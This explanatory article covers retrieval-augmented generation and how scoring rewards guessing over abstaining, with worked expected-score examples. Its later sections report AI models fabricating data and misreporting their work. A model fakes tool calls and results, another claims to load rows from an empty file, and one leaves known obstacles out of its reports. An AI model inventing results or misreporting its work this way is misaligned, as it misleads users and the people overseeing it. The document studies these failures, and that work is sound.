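# Supplying source data before a language model writes, and how this changes the reward for truthful answers

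## What supplying data before generation means

A large language model writes by continuing the text in its input. When someone asks it for a fact, it can use information stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and information that the user or the software around the model has put in its input. Supplying data first means putting the source material in that input before the model starts to write, so that it can read the answer instead of having to recall it.

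An analyst might ask a language model for a one-paragraph summary of a company's latest quarterly results. If the analyst supplies nothing else, the model has only its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can recall from its weights. If the quarter closed after training ended, the results aren't in those weights. The model can still write a fluent paragraph with a revenue figure, a growth rate and a remark about margins, but the numbers will be guesses. If the analyst attaches the results statement, it becomes part of the *context*, which is everything the model has to read when it produces an answer (the question, any instructions, earlier conversation, attached files, search results). The model then has to read and condense the statement rather than recall the results.

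Models recall such figures poorly even when the numbers are old and public. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on the annual revenue of named companies, using about 197,000 questions on 17,621 companies listed in the United States. Any answer within 10% of the true figure counted as correct. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, was correct for 54.17% of companies for 2017 and 6.32% for 1995. The models are old, so current ones probably recall more. Less expectedly, the models gave both more correct and more wrong figures for large companies, so knowing more about a company did not make them more cautious about it.

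Models answer much more accurately with the source in the input, but they still make errors. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, tested models on the same questions with and without the relevant source page. It reports that the page produced large gains for every model, far larger than the gains from letting the model reason at length. The ranking of models also changed, so recalling and reading are evidently different abilities. Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini when both answered from memory, but above it when both had the page.

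A model can also be given a figure and write a different one. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes models working from an extract of a chip maker's annual report, which put data-centre revenue growth at 142% and contained no dollar amounts. The base model repeated the 142% figure. Two versions of it with extra financial training wrote growth figures between 11% and 14% and added a revenue figure of 1.3 billion dollars.

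### Mistakes, inventions and admissions

A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Fabrication* overlaps with hallucination but differs from it. It means inventing data, sources or completed work that the model did not have or do. A made-up revenue figure that happens to be close to the real one is a fabrication but not a hallucination, and the scoring that Shah and colleagues used would count it as a success. *Abstention* means saying that one does not know or cannot answer. IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* describes a chatbot that fails to abstain. An employee asks how much maternity leave she gets, and the chatbot, which has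 no access to the policy, replies "Take as long as you want."

Tone is a poor guide to which kind of answer a reader has received. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging does carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

A false statement is not always dishonest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee who is paranoid and believes in a bribe that does not exist. He bases his call on that belief, so he is honest even though the call is untruthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. "Belief" is an awkward word for a program, but *The MASK Benchmark* gives it a workable meaning: a model that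 believes Paris is the capital of France will give that answer when asked directly and will also rely on it in related tasks. *HACK* (2025) makes the same distinction, which it credits to earlier work by Evans and colleagues, between answers that conflict with a model's internal knowledge and answers that are merely wrong.

If a model repeats a wrong 1995 revenue figure it learned in training, that is an honest mistake. If it writes "according to the report you attached" when nothing is attached, the error is much harder to excuse, because the context shows that there is no report. A guessed birthday falls somewhere in between. A model with no information about the date has no true date to hide. But a random date is wrong 364 times in 365, so there is ample reason to think the statement false, and the model still presents it as fact. Much of what people call hallucination looks like this.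 Supplied data can correct the honest mistake fairly directly, by giving the model an accurate record to use instead of its memory. Whether it also prevents the blind guess depends on whether the data includes the missing fact.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The commonest way to supply data is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG: a system searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and converted each chunk z into a list of numbers, a vector d(z), that represents its meaning. They did the same for each question x, giving q(x). A chunk's relevance rose with the product d(z)·q(x), which is large when the two vectors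 point the same way. The system fetched the best few chunks, joined each to the question, and had a small language model write from them. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y was a weighted sum over the fetched chunks:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

Here p(z|x) is the relevance weight of a chunk, and p(y|x, z) is the probability that the model writes y after reading that chunk. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model that answered without retrieving any text. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the collection with a newer one updated what the system could answer, without any retraining.

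They trained the search component and the writer together. Today the writer is usually an existing model used without further training, and the passages go into its prompt. For the analyst's question, with a few thousand company filings to search, the process runs roughly as follows.

The system first splits the documents, because whole filings are too long to search well. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that splitting text into fixed-length windows is fast but cuts it in the middle of a thought. This can be harmful with financial data, where a row of revenue figures separated from the heading that names the quarter is worse than no row at all.

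It then *indexes* the chunks, ideally in two ways. A keyword index finds exact matches and is safer for names and identifiers. An index of meaning vectors finds paraphrases, so a question about "sales" can match a passage about "revenue". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing both indexes and keeping headings and timestamps with the text. All these steps happen before anyone asks a question.

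When the question arrives, the system turns it into one or more queries and searches for a broad set of candidates. A slower, more accurate model can then rank the candidates and discard the weak ones. This step is worth the extra time because, as Tang and colleagues note, models use long contexts poorly and padding the context makes their output worse.

Inserting the selected passages into the prompt is simple. In the experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the system pasted the five best chunks above the question, under a one-line instruction to answer from that context, and sent it all to GPT-5. The model then writes its answer, but nothing forces it to use only the passages. Lewis and colleagues found their system right 11.8% of the time on Natural Questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it was still answering from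 its weights, which helps when the weights are right.

### Handing over the record, or letting the model look for it

Often nobody needs to search. If the analyst's software already knows which company and which quarter are at issue, it can fetch that row from a database and put it in the prompt. This is *data injection*: inserting known records, such as a table, a file or a database result, without a search by relevance. (It has nothing to do with prompt injection, a security attack that hides instructions in a model's input.)

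Search and database lookup behave differently when the record is missing. A search set to return the five best matches always returns five chunks, so if the right quarter is not in the collection, it will return text from the previous quarter or from a competitor. A database lookup for a specific company and date returns an empty result, which is easy to notice. However, a lookup requires someone to know in advance which record the question needs, and no one knows that for an open question such as why margins fell.

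Many systems combine injection and retrieval. IBM Research describes an employee who wants to know whether she can take her remaining holiday in half days. The system pulls her leave balance from her HR file (injection), searches the company's policies for the rule on half days (retrieval), and puts both in the prompt.

Supplying the data and having the system find it are two ends of a continuum, as the experiments in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) show. The system searches all the filings, then only the correct filing, then only the correct pages of it. Each restriction leaves less to find, so more of the task is reading, and the gaps between the scores show where the errors arise.

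In a third arrangement, the model controls the search. It decides whether to look anything up, writes the query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. Tang and colleagues call this agentic RAG and define it by whether the designer or the model controls the sequence of steps. It still counts as supplying data first because the results enter the context before the final answer. The model can recover from a bad first query, which is impossible with a single fixed pass. But it also has to judge whether it needs to search, and Tang and colleagues point out that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. For example, an analyst's assistant that seems to recall the quarter's revenue may never open the filing.

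### What "reward" means here

"Reward" here refers to scoring that took place earlier, during training. When the summary reaches the analyst, no one scores it and the model's weights don't change.

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns the raters' tastes as well as their judgement. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so sounding sure can raise an answer's score whether or not its facts are right.

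The rest comes from the choices developers make after running their models through standard tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the results influence the choice of data, architecture and algorithms, and ultimately which models get deployed. In their example, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. A team that chose by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, even if nobody on the team wanted a model that guesses.

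Past scoring shapes a deployed model's habits, including that of giving a specific, confident answer where a careful person would admit ignorance. Supplying the results statement doesn't remove this habit, but the specific, confident answer can now also be true. This fairly clearly favors truthful answers, though how much depends on how a scoring scheme treats errors and abstentions.

Supplied data may help simply because reading is easier than remembering. That can explain the gains in *ListQA* without a theory of incentives. Incentives become harder to ignore when the context is not *sufficient*, meaning it lacks the information for a definite answer. The model then has no answer to read and falls back on guessing. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that, even with RAG, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search doesn't find enough information.

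### Four places to intervene

Supplying data changes the model's input, so it works even when the user cannot change the model's weights. Someone has to supply the data again for every request.

A developer could instead use *knowledge fine-tuning*, which is further training meant to store new facts in the model's weights, so that it could answer the analyst's question about the quarter's revenue without being given the data. Tang and colleagues are unenthusiastic about this because it requires access to the weights, costs more as the data grows, and can damage the model's existing abilities. *Reward fine-tuning* changes how answers are scored during training, and developers can also change the scoring in the tests they use to choose between models. Neither change teaches the model anything about the quarter, but either can make it more likely to admit that it doesn't know. *Post-hoc verification*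 checks each claim in the finished draft against evidence, then corrects, flags or blocks the answer.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, instead sort remedies for hallucination into those based on prompts, retrieval, reasoning and training. The training group includes both storing new facts and changing how answers are scored, although a model can gain facts without becoming more willing to abstain, and vice versa.

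The four places overlap. A checker that verifies the analyst's summary needs the company's filing, which could also have gone into the prompt at the start, so the choice there is largely about when to supply the document. Tang and colleagues also describe a method that trains a small set of weight changes for each document and merges the relevant set into the model when a question arrives, which combines retrieval and fine-tuning. A firm can also use several remedies together. Alansari and Luqman found no single approach that eliminates hallucination, and they expect most from combining retrieval with better prompting, reasoning and training.

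## How supplied data changes the expected score of a truthful answer

Giving a model the source raises the probability that its answer is right. How much this helps depends on how low that probability is without the source, and on how the scoring treats a model that probably doesn't know the answer.

### Why so many facts are missing

Some facts follow from a rule, and a model can get them right without ever having seen them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754 as an example. Other facts are arbitrary. Nothing about *The Shining* implies that it came out in 1977, so a model has to have read the date somewhere. Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, and so, more or less, are the figures in a quarterly report. (Last quarter's revenue narrows the range, but it doesn't give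 the number.)

Kalai and colleagues proved in 2026 that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leaves it wrong on arbitrary facts at least about as often as such facts appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

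N is the number of training examples, and s is the share whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point. If s is 20%, the floor is therefore about 19%, minus δ, which measures miscalibration.

The facts a model has seen only once set the floor because they indicate how much it has never seen, even though it may remember those facts perfectly well. Someone who reads obituaries at random and keeps coming across new names can expect the next name to be new as well. Alan Turing used this intuition to estimate the chance that the next draw is new, which is roughly the share of draws so far that occurred only once. The rest of the proof concerns the unseen questions. A model's output can't depend on an answer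 that was never in its training data, so Kalai and colleagues imagine picking the answer at random after training has finished, which leaves a bigger or cleverer model with no advantage.

This explains why the model doesn't know the date. It gives one anyway because pretraining pushes it towards calibration, which δ measures. δ compares the probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely with the probability of those responses in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would predict the text better. A model that abstained on everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because its training text mostly gives answers and people seldom write that they don't know a birthday.

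The theorem therefore applies to models that have just finished pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and although doing so makes it less calibrated in this sense, the tradeoff is worthwhile.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by training very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The share of facts seen once would alone suggest twice that increase, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Small language models fine-tuned on invented biographies showed the same tendency.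 These models were all tiny by current standards, so the experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size.

Removing rare facts from the training data to fix the problem would have a drawback, because those facts seem to be useful for more than recall. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that appeared only once, and the models trained with larger shares made more correct discoveries about cases absent from training.

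Supplying data breaks the theorem's central assumption, which is that neither the question nor the training data reveals the answer. The training data stays the same, but the prompt now includes a record that contains the answer. The model now has to find a figure in a text and repeat it, a pattern that is common in its training data. This makes an arbitrary fact more like the inequality, which a model can get right without having seen it before. The model can still misread the record, but the theorem no longer sets a lower bound on its errors.

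### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score is positive when p(1 + L) > L, or p > L/(1 + L). That fraction is the *confidence threshold*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

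Most popular tests have no penalty for wrong answers. With L = 0, the threshold is zero and some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, which Kalai and colleagues call Observation 1. This is because at least one of the possible answers must have some chance of being right, while abstaining always earns nothing. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than admitting ignorance earns.

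When a model doesn't have the source, the truthful reply is "I don't know", which has a lower expected score than a guess under ordinary scoring. If the prompt includes the source, the model can truthfully give the figure, and an invented figure can't have a higher expected score, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. This doesn't require the people who run the tests to change their scoring, but that scoring still favours a guess whenever the source doesn't help.

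The size of the change depends on p. A model with a 10% chance of being right should answer only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1/9. If the source raises that chance to 95%, the model should answer at any penalty below 19. Between those two penalties, the model should abstain without the source and answer with it. Below 1/9 it should answer either way, but the source raises its chance of being right from 10% to 95%.

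### A worked example with short questions

As a hypothetical example, suppose p is 0.1 without the source. The source contains the answer to 80% of questions, which raises p to 0.95 for those questions and leaves it at 0.1 for the other 20%. Suppose also that the model estimates p accurately and picks whichever reply has the higher expected score.

| Penalty L | Source supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Average score |
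|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0 | Yes | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0.78 |
| 1 | No | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 1 | Yes | 76% | 4% | 20% | 0.72 |

With no penalty, supplying a source cuts errors from 90% to 22%. Of those 22 points, 4 come from misreading a source that has the answer (5% of 80%), and 18 come from guessing when the source doesn't have it (90% of 20%). Better search would therefore reduce errors more here than better reading. If the source contained the answer 95% of the time, errors would fall to about 9%.

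With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5. Without the source, the model abstains on every question, so it makes no errors. With the source, it answers 76% of questions correctly and 4% incorrectly, and abstains on the remaining 20% rather than guessing. Retrieval can therefore increase hallucination, even when it gives the user many more correct answers.

The example also suggests what a model would learn if developers used this scoring in training. Without the source and with no penalty, the model earns points on 10 questions in 100, all from lucky guesses. With the source, it earns points on 78, and 76 of those are for answers it found in the source. Because training reinforces whatever earns points, it would reinforce bluffing when the source is missing and almost entirely reinforce reading when it is supplied. This seems to be the best argument that supplied data improves incentives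 as well as information.

The average score of 0.72 depends on the generous assumption that the model can tell whether the source contains the answer. If it couldn't, it would estimate a 78% chance of being right on every question, answer all of them even with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and get 22% wrong. Its average score would drop to 0.56.

### A worked example with reports

A summary of a company's quarter is harder to grade than an answer about a birthday, because the person who asked for it may not have the figures and so might not notice that the report is invented. Suppose an invented report scores 1 if nobody notices and −1 if somebody does, and the chance of being caught is 0.3. Inventing the report then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If admitting that the data never arrived scores 0.2, inventing the report has the higher expected score.

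With the data supplied, the model can also write an honest full report. Its score is 1 minus the effort of using the data, which is higher than the expected score for inventing a report if the effort is less than 0.6. The score for admitting failure can stay as low as it was, because the model no longer has a failure to admit.

The 0.6 depends on the chance of catching an invention. If that chance is d, inventing earns 1 − 2d, and the honest report scores higher when the effort lowers its score by less than 2d. At d = 0.05, the effort would have to lower it by less than 0.1. Supplied data makes an honest report possible and easy, but if nobody ever caught an invention, inventing would still score higher whenever honesty took any effort at all. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related limit. If honest and fabricated reports look identical to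 a supervisor who sees only the text, no method of training on that supervisor's rewards can converge on honesty.

"Effort" here means the extra text the model has to generate, the searches it has to run and the risk of losing its way in a long file, all of which lower the expected score if training favours short or quick answers. Using one row from a database takes almost no effort, but using a folder of two hundred filings takes much more. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports that a model given more documents to audit than it could process invented plausible absurdities instead of finding the ones the experimenters had planted. The model may have been unable to do the task rather than saving effort, but the audit is no more useful to its reader in either case.

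### Incentives, or just reading?

The arithmetic so far treats a model as picking the reply with the best expected score. A simpler account, called *plain conditioning*, is that a language model continues the text it is given. If the prompt contains the revenue figure, that figure is the most likely continuation of a question about revenue, and this explanation doesn't involve rewards.

A good deal of the evidence for supplying data fits plain conditioning perfectly well. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) tested an embodied agent, which acts in an environment rather than just answering questions. With the same weights, adding retrieved records of past experience to the input raised the agent's success rate by 34 percentage points. No reward had changed. (The comparison was exploratory, and it measured success at tasks rather than truthfulness.)

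If models weighed expected scores as they answered, they should abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer rises, even if the information stays the same. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tests this on 11 frontier models. The prompt contains a question and a scoring rule, under which "I don't know" scores 0 points and a wrong answer loses, for example, 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

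*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The penalties made almost no difference to how often models abstained, although the models did express doubt when asked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 under the heavier penalties, on a scale where abstaining every time scores 0. It would have averaged −0.09 if it had abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below the threshold. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little.

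The wording of a prompt can affect abstention far more than the stakes it states. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Moon tested 12 versions of small open models under a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. This looks very much like plain conditioning, in which putting the words "I abstain" in the prompt makes them a likelier continuation.

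Moon also told the models the probability p that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare p with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this comparison, but raising the threshold still barely affected whether they answered questions themselves.

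Earlier turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) kept the evidence fixed and varied how earlier turns stated a claim. When the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised abstention by 41 points in gpt-oss, and a confident earlier assistant turn lowered it by 32 points in Gemma. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of those abstentions may just mean "I can't confirm that".

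Other evidence, however, suggests that something like a comparison between p and a threshold does go on inside the model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on one group from that on the other, and added the difference back while the model worked on new questions. Pushing towards high confidence made it abstain less, and pushing towards low confidence made it abstain more. Supplied data could plausibly work by raising the confidence that enters this comparison.

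Models can also adjust their threshold for answering to some extent. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, though not very precisely. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated scoring rules also abstained more when the threshold was higher. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the near-total indifference Moon found may not apply to the strongest systems.

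Detection seems to matter too. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models report which factors lay behind a result, under different rules for auditing the reports. A rule that rewarded leaving factors out led models to omit more of them. The effect was clearer in the two strongest models, when they had more rounds and running feedback on their scores. Plain conditioning could also explain this, since the feedback was text in the prompt, but the models' response to their scores is much what the incentive account predicts.

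The flat responses show that many models don't calculate expected scores on the spot, but incentives may still matter. A habit of always answering, left over from past scoring, could well persist when a prompt mentions a penalty of 100. Such a habit would produce roughly the result Wang and colleagues found.

In the example with short questions, answers improve under both accounts for the 80% of questions whose answer is in the source. The accounts differ only on the other 20%, where the model has no figure to copy and habits from past scoring may determine whether it guesses.

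An experiment to separate the incentive account from plain conditioning would have to vary the scoring in training. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained model with penalties of 0, 1 and 9 for wrong answers, then give every copy the same questions in three conditions: with a source that has the answer, with a source that lacks it, and with no source. Under both accounts, all the copies should do well when the source has the answer. When it doesn't, the copy trained without a penalty should guess and the copy trained with a penalty of 9 should mostly abstain if the incentive account is right. If plain conditioning is the full explanation, the copies should behave alike. The original pretrained model would be a useful control because nobody has scored its answers. If the source helps it as much as it helps the copies, reward isn't needed to explain the gain.

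The test would need several wordings of each prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples that showed when to abstain at two stated thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not in those examples, the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to over 93%. With only one wording, the experimenters could easily have mistaken a response to the phrasing for a response to the stakes.

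A test that sets the source against the reward would be more decisive. Researchers could leave a true growth figure in the prompt and train the model with a grader that prefers higher figures. The model should keep copying the true figure if plain conditioning explains its behaviour, but its figures should creep upwards if the incentive account is right. Researchers could also put the file behind a search tool and vary how many points the model loses in training for opening it. Invented figures should become common once that penalty exceeds 2d, according to the arithmetic in the report example, whereas plain conditioning gives no reason to expect a change at that point.

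## What models do when needed data is missing and when it is delivered

The simplest way to test the effect of supplying data is to give a model the same requests with and without access to the data. Several developers and researchers have done this. Others have studied logs from systems where the data sometimes failed to arrive. Logs include failures that nobody staged, but whatever stopped the data from arriving may also have affected the answer.

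### Browsing off and on

OpenAI charted how often GPT-5 and several older models made false claims, in separate charts for web browsing off and on. The prompts came from three sets and called for long, detailed answers about general concepts (LongFact-Concepts) or particular things such as places (LongFact-Objects), or for biographies (FActScore). Each cell below gives the rate with browsing off, then on. The chart with browsing on leaves out gpt-5-main and GPT-4o.

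| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% (off only) | 1.3% (off only) | 6.9% (off only) |
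| GPT-4o | 0.9% (off only) | 1.1% (off only) | 5.6% (off only) |

On biographies, browsing cut the rate of false claims by 73% to 86% in all five models that had it. On general concepts it helped much less, and o4-mini got worse. One would expect this pattern from the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, because biographies are full of arbitrary facts such as dates and places.

In all three sets in the same charts, gpt-5-thinking made fewer false claims with browsing off than o3 did with browsing on. The changes between the two models therefore improved accuracy more than web access did for o3, which is a reason not to overstate the effect of supplied data.

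The comparison may understate the effect of delivering data, because a model that is allowed to browse may not search, or may miss the right page. But the rate is a share of the claims a model makes, so a model that wrote fewer or safer claims with browsing on would also score better.

Second-hand accounts of the GPT-5.2 results show a similar gap. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and 5.8% with browsing. These rates seem to measure something different from GPT-5's much lower ones. Aigazine describes the 5.8% as the share of responses with at least one major error, and puts the share of incorrect claims at 0.8%. A long response makes many claims, so it is more likely to include an incorrect one.

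### Taking the tools away

Without browsing, a model can still recall a good deal about a famous person, but it can't recall the result of a calculation that nobody has run. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) built an assistant for a kind of metal 3D printing in which a laser melts thin layers of powder. An engineer asks about a laser power and speed in plain language, and Claude Opus 4.5 passes the numbers to a separate predictive model that estimates, for example, how much molten metal will spatter. The researchers gave the assistant 145 prompts five times each, then repeated all the runs with the same language model and instructions but no tools.

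In 385 runs with tools, Claude reported a spatter value that a tool had returned, and every value matched the tool's output to within 1%. Without tools, Claude wrote out an invented tool call as text in 612 of its 755 answers. It never said that it had no access to the predictive model.

The figure of 612 is easy to misread, because in 62.9% of the runs without tools the answer stopped at the fake call. The engineer would then have received useless markup but no false number. Claude went on to invent the tool's reply in 17.5% of runs. One invented reply gave a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval.

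The instructions partly caused the fake calls by requiring Claude to use tools for every quantitative answer. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani replaced the instructions with a neutral prompt that only described the assistant's role, the fake calls disappeared. But 90% of the answers to 505 requests for predictions still gave a number, a verdict or recommended settings, and none mentioned that no predictive model was available. A third prompt required Claude to say when no model was available and not to invent outputs. Claude said so in 80% of answers, though most of those also gave estimates, and another 16% gave a substantive answer without the warning. A clearly labelled estimate is honest, but an engineer might still enter it into the machine.

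A smaller comparison in the same experiment tested the effect of a single missing fact. The predictive model only covers laser powers from 160 to 430 watts and speeds from 100 to 1,500 millimetres a second. If an engineer asked for something outside those limits, the software moved the request to the nearest limit and returned the values it had used to Claude, but not the limits themselves. In 8 of 50 such runs, Claude stated the range anyway and got it wrong, giving "160–240 W" in one case. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added the range to the tool's output and ran the prompts again, and all 50 answers stated it correctly. The test has only ten different prompts, but it is about as clean a demonstration as any published that supplying a missing fact can stop a model from inventing it.

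Pasted text seems to work the same way, though the evidence is thinner. In the self-published *How to Stop AI from Making Up Numbers*, Lucic tested roughly 100 documents written by models current in March 2026. With source material in the prompt, the share of unsourced numbers fell from about half to under 10%. It was 1.6% when the prompt forbade any number that wasn't in the source, compared with 7.7% when the prompt asked the model to flag its own unsourced claims. Lucic's script checks only whether a number appears in the source, so it penalizes correct figures recalled from memory and accepts false ones copied from the source. The sources were also short, and every task was to rework the supplied material.

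### A file with nothing in it

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, working as research agents, on tasks they could not honestly complete. Three of the tasks lacked data. One came with a file of machine sensor readings that had nine column headings and no rows. In another, the models were asked to prepare material for an annual electricity forecast from a single week of readings. In the third, they were asked to analyze ocean measurements in which many of the temperature, salinity and pressure values were missing.

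Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows from the empty sensor file. It named four machines, gave their typical vibration and bearing temperature, and wrote a maintenance schedule.

The safest reading of Yang and colleagues' results is that at least six of the seven models invented readings when the file was empty. They write that every model generated synthetic data in all three scenarios, but their run-by-run tables, which cover three repeats of each task, show it in only 36 of 63 runs: 18 of 21 with the empty file, 18 of 21 with the ocean measurements, and none with the week of electricity readings. The tables also show no synthetic data for GPT-5.2 in any scenario, but those entries may be mistakes, because the tables list GPT-5.2 as disclosing its use of synthetic data in five of those runs.

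In the electricity task, the agents had some real data and analysed it, which suggests that delivering data helps. But the three tasks differ in many other ways, and Yang and colleagues didn't run the sensor task with a full file. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents invent when the data is missing, but not how much delivering it would help.

In a controlled test of the instructions, Yang and colleagues reran the three tasks without the original prompt's ban on stopping because of missing data, asking questions or giving up. The number of runs with synthetic data barely changed, from 36 to 35, but the number in which the agent did not disclose this fell from 13 to 2.

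Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani saw a similar result when they changed their prompts. In both experiments, the wording had a large effect on whether the model disclosed that it had no data and a much smaller effect on whether it produced numbers. The earlier arithmetic for a quarterly report included only an undisclosed invention, an admission of failure and an honest report. These agents often invented the data and labeled it as invented, which let them hand in a finished report without lying. The label helps the reader only partly, because a disclaimer doesn't make a maintenance schedule for four nonexistent machines any more useful. Yang and colleagues also found that agents often put the caveat in a separate section and left the findings and recommendations as they were.

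### Newer models

Developers have since made progress on this. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on prompts that called for a tool the model didn't have or referred to material that wasn't there. According to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the missing-tool cases and 93.8% of the missing-material cases. The best earlier Claude models scored 61.8% and 80.8%, respectively. Those earlier models frequently made up tool calls and results, much as Opus 4.5 did in the 3D-printing experiment, whereas Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, had the best earlier score on missing tools, so a lack of general ability probably wasn't the problem.

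Models haven't improved steadily at handling missing data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 in a test of health conversations, and that it was weaker when information might be missing. OpenAI claims that the later GPT-6 Astra is better at this and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A missing file would be one such obstacle, although the passage doesn't break the result down by type of obstacle.

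Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions with no sources to consult. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Without a penalty for errors, its score would have been higher than Mythos 5's.

The strongest models also make mistakes that more data won't fix. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of how biologists fared with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. The account includes the complaint that the model cites literature of only shallow relevance, though the papers may be real.

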